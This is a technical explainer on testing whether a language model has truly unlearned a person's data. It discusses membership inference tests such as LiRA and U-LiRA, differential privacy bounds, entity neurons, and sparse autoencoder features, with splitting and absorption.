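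Suppose that losses average 2.0 for models trained with the article and 2.4 for models trained without it, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. The chatbot's loss is 2.1, which is about 2.7 times as likely if it was trained on the article as if it was not. This ratio suggests that the chatbot was trained on the article, but an investigator who wants to wrongly flag only 1% of models trained without it (the false-positive rate) needs a loss below about 1.93, where the ratio is about 14. At that threshold, the test catches 37% of the models trained on the article (the true-positive rate).

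*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) adapts LiRA to unlearning. In this version, U-LiRA, the models trained with the record go through the unlearning procedure before their loss is measured. The other models are still trained without the record, so the test compares unlearned models with retrained ones. U-LiRA is a statistical form of the comparison, with and without a person's records, that the EDPB suggests in its anonymisation draft.

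U-LiRA can also detect unlearning that was too aggressive. If retrained models have a loss of about 2.4 on Velde's article and the unlearned model has a loss of 6, the difference shows that somebody has altered the model.

### How a result bounds epsilon

The results of such a test put a lower bound on ε, because the formal definition of unlearning limits the true-positive rate (TPR) to e^ε times the false-positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Rearranging gives:

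ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose that after unlearning, the test for Velde's article flags 12% of unlearned models and still flags 1% of retrained ones. With δ at zero, ε must be at least ln(0.12 / 0.01) = ln 12, or about 2.5. Unlearning has helped, since the test flagged 37% before. But a company that promised an ε of 1 has broken its promise, because the test could then flag at most 2.7% of unlearned models.

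The calculation assumes both rates are known exactly, but the investigator has to estimate them from a limited number of models. With only 100 models in each group, a result of 12 flagged models against 1 could easily be partly luck. If the investigator instead uses the cautious ends of the two 95% confidence intervals, the lower bound on ε falls from 2.5 to about 0.15.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used enough models to avoid this problem in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, an audit of a training method whose published guarantee put ε at 0.21. They trained 100,000 small image classifiers on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. Their test correctly flagged 4,922 models as trained on the extra image and wrongly flagged 174. Even with very cautious confidence intervals, these results meant that ε had to be above 2.79.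 The guarantee failed because a programming error made the protective noise too small. They estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the original claim, but nobody could afford to train nearly that many large language models.

### Why averages hide exposed people

Many evaluations of unlearning report one average score for the whole forget set, which can hide serious risks to a few people. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses randomly about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is far more dangerous to the users it identifies.

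Real attacks show the same gap. On an image classifier, an attack that applied one loss threshold to every picture was about 60% accurate. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified essentially none of the training pictures, while LiRA identified 8.4%.

Hayes and colleagues found that this problem had made unlearning methods look better than they were. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of a standard dataset, and then made each unlearn 40 different sets of 200 pictures. Before unlearning, an average-style attack and U-LiRA both correctly judged whether a picture had been in the training data more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the average-style attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large.

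Some pictures became easier to identify after a model had supposedly unlearned them. Some retained pictures also became more exposed, including nearly 70% of them under one method. Many unlearning methods train further on the retained data, which can make the model fit those records more closely. One person's erasure request can therefore reduce someone else's privacy, and an average over the forget set will not show this.

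The same study tested Google's PaLM 2, a language model, on facts closer to Velde's case. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 special ones, including 100 questions about invented people's private lives, such as how much Jane Doe earned. They then tried to remove the private facts with two common methods. U-LiRA remained at least 80% accurate throughout, while the average-style attack made the removal look much more successful. But the model had seen each fact 15 times in a small dataset and could recite every answer, so these facts were probably much easier to detect than a single web page.

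### Results on large language models

Early results on ordinary training data were much weaker. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training set. Attacks were scored by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every attack scored below 0.6 on every type of text except computer code.

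Duan and colleagues give two main explanations. Developers usually train large models on each text only about once, so one text leaves little trace. Unseen texts also often share phrases with training texts. In the Wikipedia sample, on average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen article also appeared in the training data.

Some other researchers had reported much better results, but their attacks may have detected how recent a text was rather than whether the model had trained on it. They used articles from before the model's training cutoff as training texts and newer articles as unseen ones, so an attack could do well by recognising recent topics and vocabulary. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia, the AUC of one attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796. A company that tests its model on Velde's old article should therefore compare that article with unseen articles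 of a similar age.

None of these five attacks used LiRA's large collections of reference models, so they may have failed because the attacks were weak, not because the traces were. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When the models saw each text once and the amount of text matched their size, LiRA's best AUC was 0.699, and its AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Repeating the data strengthened the attack, raising the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797 after ten passes.

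*Hubble* shows the effect of repetition more directly, because it randomized which biographies the models saw and how often. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, four simple attacks scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on biographies that appeared once. Their scores rose to about 0.9 at 16 copies and almost exactly 1 at 64.

Newer work has not removed the difficulty. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) develops an attack that needs only a model's outputs, but still identifies the scale of training data and the overlap between seen and unseen texts as the main obstacles. *AttenMIA* (2026) instead looks for evidence of membership in the model's internal attention patterns, on the premise that outputs alone are often not enough for large language models.

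### What a failed attack leaves open

A low test score after unlearning is informative only if the same test could detect the data in the original model. If Velde's article appeared only once in the training data, a standard membership test would probably have scored close to 0.5 even before unlearning, so a similar score afterwards would not prove that the article had been erased. A company should therefore run every test on the original model as well.

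There is some merit to the argument that a record nobody can detect does no harm, whether or not anyone has unlearned it. In *Hubble*, models that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training showed no memorisation of them by the end of training. Some of Velde's data may have faded in the same way, in which case a low score would be accurate.

However, the tester has to show that the attack was strong enough to support that conclusion. Hayes and colleagues made this point about unlearning in 2024, when a stronger attack exposed records that a weaker one had missed. U-LiRA assumes that losses follow bell curves, but Hayes and colleagues show that an unlearning method can produce losses with two separate peaks, which the attack handles badly. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their chosen image had not revealed the error, this would not have confirmed the guarantee, because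 the guarantee has to hold for every possible image.

A successful membership inference attack can also be misread. In the 2025 study, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. Yet the researchers could not extract any of these in practice, and even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because membership inference detects that a record influenced the model, while extraction measures whether a user can get the record back.

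This lets a company choose its evidence. Xue and colleagues describe a model that met one standard of successful unlearning and failed another, and warn that providers could publish only the favourable results. That is harder to do if a company has to commit to its tests before running them.

### Testing a record and testing a person

Membership inference normally tests whether one exact record was in the training data, but Velde's request covers her personal data, which may appear in a Wikipedia article, a book review, a club newsletter and a dozen copies of each.

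Attacks on exact text can miss even slightly reworded versions. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in some training texts with words of similar meaning, and set the threshold so that each attack would wrongly flag 10% of unseen texts. On Wikipedia, their strongest attack flagged only 8.2% of the reworded training texts, a slightly lower rate than for unseen texts. If a blogger paraphrased Velde's article, the company would learn almost nothing about the blog post by testing the original wording.

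Testing Velde's pages one by one is not enough, because many weak traces can add up. In *Hubble*, a biography that appeared once was barely detectable, while one that appeared 16 times was easy to detect. Sixteen different pages about Velde could each go undetected by a membership test even though together they taught the model where she lives.

Like the EDPB's comparison, a record-level test misses anything the company leaves in the retain set. If the club newsletter stays there, the unlearned and retrained models both learn Velde's address from it, and U-LiRA detects no difference.

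A person-level test would follow the same procedure, but the company would treat all of Velde's records as one unit. Half of the reference models would train on all of them and the other half on none, and the investigator would combine the losses or measure the probability of particular facts about her. This could reveal influence that is too weak to see in any single record, but the company would still have to find all of her records.

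A differential privacy guarantee for each record also gives weaker protection to a person with several records. If changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, with δ at zero, then changing ten can multiply it by up to e^(10ε). A low ε of 0.5 per record becomes 5 for a person with ten records, which allows the probability to change by a factor of about 148. For erasure requests, a guarantee per person would be much more useful than one per record.

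### The case for output tests

Despite these limits, output tests measure the harm most people face. Velde doesn't want strangers to learn where she lives, and if the chatbot is available only through a website, its answers are their only way to get her address from the model. A trace in the middle layers that never affects an answer would matter much less to her. Output tests also measure behaviour directly, whereas a test of internal features has to show that the feature is connected to some behaviour.

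Output tests also need little access. Velde, a journalist or a regulator can question a public chatbot without the company's permission. Tests based on probabilities need more cooperation, because many services do not reveal them in full. LiRA needs far more, since the investigator must imitate the training procedure and have suitable data. But even with LiRA, the investigator does not have to interpret what any part of the network represents.

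Looking inside the model may not add much to membership inference. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), output-only attacks on classifiers are nearly as effective as attacks with full access to the model, because a record's final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. But *AttenMIA* takes the opposite view for large language models.

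Output tests are also good at exposing unlearning that has failed or done too much damage. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on biographies that their largest model had seen 256 times. They wanted the model to perform as if it had never seen those biographies, with no change in its performance on everything else. Output tests alone showed that no method achieved this and that all three damaged the model's memory of similar biographies it was supposed to keep.

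The case for relying on output tests is weaker when a company releases the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can look inside the model for information its answers no longer reveal, or try to restore that information with brief further training.

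## Do language models have features for individual people?

Someone who has a model's weights can look for information about Nora Velde inside the model as well as in its answers. They would need to find an internal unit that responds to her and little else. Researchers have found such units for some famous people, but the strongest evidence comes from a single model, and almost none of it concerns anyone as obscure as Velde.

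### Entity cells

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single neurons that respond to one person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for similar neurons, which they call "entity cells", in language models. An entity can be a person, a place, an organisation or a film.

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron responds to one pattern in the activation and adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its response, back to the activation. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that gave the clearest results, has 28 layers and about 530,000 neurons.

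To find Donald Trump's cell, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded how strongly every neuron responded at the last token of the name. They then compared each response, a, with the same neuron's responses to 399 generic prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's responses to the generic prompts, and S is its stability score across the prompts about Trump. The full formulas also include a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Suppose one neuron's z averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6. The first neuron scores 64, and the second scores only 24 because its z varies more. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate cell.

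Yona and colleagues did this for 200 popular entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidate neurons were in the first six layers. Most misspellings and rewordings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and "Paris" in several languages led to its own shared neuron, so these neurons respond to more than one way of writing a name.

However, the score does not penalise a neuron for responding to other entities. In the published list of cells, Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. If Velde had a cell, it might also respond to her brother.

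### Suppressing and injecting a cell

A neuron could respond to Obama's name without affecting what the model can recall about him. Yona and colleagues therefore first tested the cells' effect on recall by suppressing them. They multiplied a cell's strength by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3, and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. For Obama, recall fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Trump, the control, fell only to 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed this test, meaning that suppressing them substantially reduced recall for the matching entity without destabilising the model.

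At −3, a neuron subtracts three times what it would normally add, which pushes the activation away from Obama. The drop to 0.123 therefore does not show that the model would fail to recognize Obama if his neuron were simply inactive, which is what an erasure check would look for. Passing the test also does not guarantee that a neuron is specific to one entity. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, and both passed. The same is true of Madrid and its football club.

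The other test worked in the opposite direction. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activation at X to the average for many entities, and then switched on one cell. With the real names in place, the model had the right answer among its five most likely next tokens for 109 of 262 questions. Switching on the correct entity's cell recovered 63.3% of those 109 answers. The average activation alone recovered 1.8%, as did switching on another entity's cell.

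These figures may somewhat overstate the effect, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. For each entity, they tried nine injection strengths and reported the best one, and they scored only the first token of each answer. The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is probably too wide for these choices to explain fully, but a fixed strength might well give a lower figure.

Only 48 of the 200 entities are people, and 26 of those have cells that passed the suppression test. The 26 include Thor and Krishna, and several single names such as Peter and Paul, where it is unclear whether the neuron responds to a person or to a common name. Even in the most favourable model, the cells for some extremely famous people failed, including those for George Washington, Mark Twain and Johann Sebastian Bach.

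### Weaker results in other models

After Qwen2.5-7B was further trained to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same cell, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. Results for the newer Qwen3-8B were more mixed. Its Obama test was noisy enough that Yona and colleagues also reported one on London.

In models from other developers, they could still find candidates, but few of these passed both tests:

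| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection | Same cell across name variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

By comparison, 75 of the 131 cells in Qwen2.5-7B passed a similar injection test. OLMo looks like the best of the other four models, but suppressing a cell in OLMo also damaged recall for the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of languages in Qwen's training data may explain the difference. Their method also picks out individual neurons, so it could miss a person whom a model represents with several neurons. Whatever the cause, a regulator could not assume that a check developed on one company's model would work on another's.

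### SAE features for famous people

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find directions that no single neuron represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They found features for famous people, as well as for cities, monuments and abstract ideas such as sarcasm. Many features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text.

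Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that a feature's concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's strength changes the model's behaviour accordingly. To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it.

For an auditor to treat an inactive feature as proof that Velde's data is gone, the feature must be active whenever the model uses information about her. Anthropic's two checks don't establish this, because a feature could pass both and still be inactive on half of the passages about its subject.

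A feature can also seem more specific than it is, because researchers usually name it after the texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a feature for errors in code also fires on many things that are not errors. Raising the activation threshold would remove some false alarms but miss some real errors. A "Nora Velde" feature might likewise respond weakly to other Belgian botanists, and a threshold high enough to exclude them could also miss a weak remaining trace of her.

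The dictionaries are also incomplete. All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Information about a person in that remainder would not appear in any feature.

### Are single neurons good enough?

Many researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

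*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had largely misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original examples. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative responses as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

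Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic evidence. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That is much easier than an auditor's task, which would be to distinguish passages about Velde from passages about other moss experts in Ghent. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some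 neurons have several unrelated roles.

They found that a model needs only a small share of its neurons at any moment. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised its prediction loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so an auditor of a large model has many more active neurons to account for.

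In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

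That neuron has one clear function, but it isn't specific to any one John. An engineer who switched it off to erase one John would affect the others too. Cammarata's example of a "Trump neuron" is closer to a person-specific unit, but it also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. So even if Cammarata is right that neurons have clear functions, most of them could still be useless for identifying a person.

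Neurons do have a practical advantage over SAE features for verification. They are part of the model, so two auditors examining the same weights will examine the same neurons, whereas two SAEs trained on the same activations can end up with different features. *Position* (2025) reports a consistency score of about 0.80 between separately trained SAEs of a suitable design, where 1 means a perfect match. The score depends on how frequent the features are, so features for rare names may be less consistent. Two auditors using separately trained SAEs could therefore disagree in good faith about whether Velde has a feature.

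### Features that mark a name as known

Some features respond to whether a model recognises a name, regardless of whose name it is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find such features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

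For each feature and each of the four types of entity, the researchers calculated how often the feature was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 for players but only 0.1 for songs, while another scores 0.6 for all four types. They would choose the second feature, because they wanted one that works for every type of entity.

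A "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. An "unknown" feature responds to the invented player Wilson Brown, the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

Both features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost every question in a test. The same change could make it refuse even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The features seem to work partly by changing attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made later parts of the model attend less to the name and left them less able to extract facts from it.

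The two features cannot identify Velde, because the same two respond to both a basketball player and a city. If the "known" feature is active on her name before unlearning and inactive afterwards, the model has probably stopped treating the name as familiar. But it may still hold facts about her. In the experiment with the famous player, the model refused to answer even though the researchers had removed no facts from it.

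### Recognising a name and storing the facts

The player's case shows that a model can fail to recognise a name while still holding facts about the person. When Gemma answers a question about someone, its early layers combine the tokens of the name at the name's last token. Later attention heads extract the relevant fact and move it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. An entity cell acts near the start of this process. Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to facts distributed elsewhere in the model.

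Their injection test supports this. When the question left out Obama's name, activating his neuron could still lead the model to his wife's name, which a single neuron in an early layer is unlikely to contain. If an engineer edited the model so that the words "Barack Obama" no longer activated the neuron, the model would stop answering questions that name him, but anyone who switched the neuron back on might still get the facts.

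The facts themselves seem harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. In the Obama result, changing one neuron was enough, perhaps because blocking access to everything about a person requires fewer changes than altering one stored fact. The models also differ. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron comes from a Llama model closely related to one in which only 5 of 40 cells passed the injection test.

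Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. A fact about where Velde lives might involve neurons for Belgian cities, botanists and home addresses. An auditor could interpret each of these neurons, but all of them would stay active after a successful erasure, because the model also uses them for other people.

A cell that responds to a person's name also covers only one way of retrieving facts about them. A question about "the woman who wrote the moss guide" does not name her, so a cell for "Nora Velde" might never become active even if the answer is about her. Checking her cell would then not show whether the model still connects the moss guide with Ghent.

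### How often does a person have to appear?

An SAE has a limited number of features, and training favors using them for common concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts require SAEs with more features. Roughly, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared once in every N tokens, where N is the number of live features, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

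Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were dead, which leaves about 12 million. A concept would therefore need to appear about once in every 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting a feature. Suppose Velde's name appears 50 times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, or once in every 200 billion. If the relationship holds that far, an SAE would need around 200 billion live features to have the same chance of including her, about 17,000 times as many as this one. If engineers train the SAE on a random sample of 10 billion tokens, there is only about a 5% chance that her name appears in the sample at all.

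A model can know about something even when researchers find no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A retired botanist is far less well known than a London borough, so a feature for that person is probably even harder to find.

Results on the TOFU benchmark can make person-specific features look easier to find than they would be in practice, because an SAE trained on the benchmark's question-answer pairs would be exposed to every author constantly.

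Most people are unlikely to have their own neuron in a language model. Even if every one of Qwen2.5-7B's 530,000 neurons represented a different person, most people mentioned on the web would not have one. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If language models represent people similarly, Velde might share a neuron with other botanists. Yona and colleagues tested only popular entities, so their results cannot show whether lesser-known people have their own neurons.

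A model may also be able to identify someone without a dedicated unit. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mentions of the same entity produce similar activations in five models. In Llama-2 7B, activations for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input layer but separated by layer 8. Twenty dimensions distinguished entities almost as well as the full 4,096. This is plausible because 20 dimensions that can each be high or low already allow about a million combinations.

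A model like this could represent Velde as a combination of values, some of which it also uses for other people, so there would be no single unit for an engineer to switch off or an auditor to watch. However, Sakata and colleagues needed labelled mentions to find the 20 dimensions, and they excluded entities with fewer than five mentions. Their results do not show whether a model can distinguish someone it has read about only once or twice from other people.

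An engineer could try to overcome the shortage of features by training a small SAE on many passages about Velde. It might well learn a feature for her, since her name would be among the most common patterns in its data. But even an unfamiliar name produces a recognisable pattern of activations, because the model still processes its tokens. The new feature could therefore respond to "Nora Velde" even in a model that was never trained on text about her. To test for this, the engineer would have to repeat the procedure on a model trained without her data.

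## What happens when one person's information is split across features?

Even if an SAE learns a feature for Nora Velde, that feature may respond to only some of the text about her. Other features can respond to the rest, so the Velde feature can be zero while the model still holds information about her. This can happen in two ways, called splitting and absorption.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Velde's feature might split into one for texts about her book and one for texts about her family, and an auditor who finds both can monitor both.

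Absorption is harder to notice. The general feature still looks normal, but it doesn't activate on some inputs where it should, because a narrower feature includes its direction.

Suppose a model represents Velde with a direction v and "Velde in court" with a direction c. Both have length one, and they are at right angles. The model uses c only for texts about a lawsuit over her garden wall, and those texts always involve v as well. An ordinary text about her therefore produces the activation v, and a court text produces v + c. An SAE with two features to spare could represent these texts in either of two ways:

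| Features in the dictionary | Code on an ordinary text | Code on a court text | Sum of strengths on a court text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velde (v) and court (c) | Velde 1, court 0 | Velde 1, court 1 | 2 |
| Velde (v) and merged, (v + c)/√2 | Velde 1, merged 0 | Velde 0, merged 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct every text perfectly. The merged feature needs a strength of √2 (about 1.41), the length of v + c. Since the sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of strengths, training favours the merged version. The encoder for Velde's feature learns to measure v minus c, which gives 1 on an ordinary text and 1 − 1 = 0 on a court text, even though the model's activation there still contains v at full strength.

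Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a general version of this result. They let an SAE move gradually from separate features (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1), and show that the penalty keeps falling while the reconstruction stays perfect. Their merged direction can grow longer than one, which brings the sum down to 1. If every direction keeps a length of one, as SAE training usually requires, the sum on a court text is

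(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls from 2 to about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Absorption reduces the penalty however rare the court texts are, as long as there are some. It also occurs in SAEs that limit the number of active features instead of penalising their strengths, because a merged feature counts as one toward the limit rather than two.

Absorption can also be partial. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, the strength of the general concept varied from input to input. The general feature's activation was 0.22 instead of 1 when both concepts were at full strength, and zero when the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75. In another experiment, the narrower concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature's activation was 0.67 when both were present.

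A person's own feature can also absorb part of a more general one, which then stops responding to that person. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A feature for people who live in Ghent could likewise stop responding to texts about Velde, and an auditor watching that feature would wrongly conclude that the model no longer knew where she lived.

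### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption, researchers need to know when a feature should be active. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because it is easy to check which letter a word starts with. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, and then looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe.

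In one SAE, a feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead. This feature's direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the S probe, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

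They turned this kind of case into an absorption rate in four steps:

1. Find the features that together track a letter, adding another whenever it raises the F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those features are silent.
3. For each such word, estimate how much every other active feature contributes to the model's answer.
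4. Count an absorption if the top contributor points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and clearly outweighs the next feature.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser SAEs.

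"A is for Absorption" describes its absorption rate as an underestimate, because the rate leaves out partial absorption and absorption by several features together. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

Spelling is very different from biography, so these rates may not carry over to people. But the cause probably does, because absorption requires one concept to always occur with another, and every text about Velde's lawsuit is also about Velde.

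### Does a larger dictionary help?

An auditor who chooses a small dictionary to reduce absorption risks the opposite fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how an SAE with too few features for all the concepts in a model mixes correlated concepts together, which it calls hedging. In a toy SAE with a single feature and two concepts, one of which appeared only alongside the other, the feature picked up the narrower concept at about a quarter of the strength of the general one. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was worst in the small dictionaries but never disappeared. A Velde feature in a small dictionary might therefore include part of the concept "moss" and respond to other moss experts.

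Hatua and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size using TOFU's invented authors. They trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features at every layer of four models and used each SAE to suppress the target authors' features. They measured selectivity, the increase in the model's loss on the target author divided by the increase on retained authors. A selectivity of 1 means the loss increased equally on both.

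They also measured overlap among the 2,048 features that most favoured the target author. Overlap is the number of features active for both the target and the retained authors, divided by the number active for either. An overlap of 1 means the same features are active for both.

| Model | Selectivity, 4,000 features | Selectivity, 64,000 features | Overlap, 4,000 features | Overlap, 64,000 features |
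|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.885 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.972 | 0.455 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.899 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.909 | 0.739 |

Larger dictionaries improved selectivity most in the two largest models and slightly reduced it in GPT-2 Small. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary helps only if the model represents the authors separately. The overlap figures broadly support this, but they are hard to compare across dictionary sizes because 2,048 features make up half of the smallest dictionary and about 3% of the largest. In Llama, overlap rose as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 features, even though selectivity improved. Across all of Llama's live features, however, overlap fell from 0.944 to 0.331.

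Even in Llama's largest dictionary, about three quarters of the active features that most favoured the target author also responded to retained authors, so few of them could have been person-specific. This may be partly because Hatua and colleagues trained the SAEs on text about the retained authors, which made the SAEs unlikely to learn a feature for a target author.

The selectivity ratio also doesn't show how much damage an intervention does. With Llama's smallest dictionary, median perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 8.2 on target authors and 3.0 on retained ones. With the largest, it rose by 132.7 on target authors and 23.8 on retained ones. Selectivity roughly doubled, while the harm to retained authors grew about eightfold.

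The choice of layer mattered too, but no layer or depth was consistently best across the four models. An auditor of a new model would have to find a suitable layer by experiment.

### Features made of other features

A feature for a person may be a combination of more general features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small dictionary with six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, needs two features to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information about colours or shapes.

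To see whether real features combine in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features from an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. As a check, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

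The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie partly in the remaining 45%.

The more basic directions closely resembled features from ordinary SAEs with small dictionaries. Whether an SAE represents Einstein with one feature or a combination of several therefore depends partly on the size of its dictionary. With a small dictionary, Velde might appear only as a combination of "botanist", "Belgium" and "author", with no feature of her own even before unlearning.

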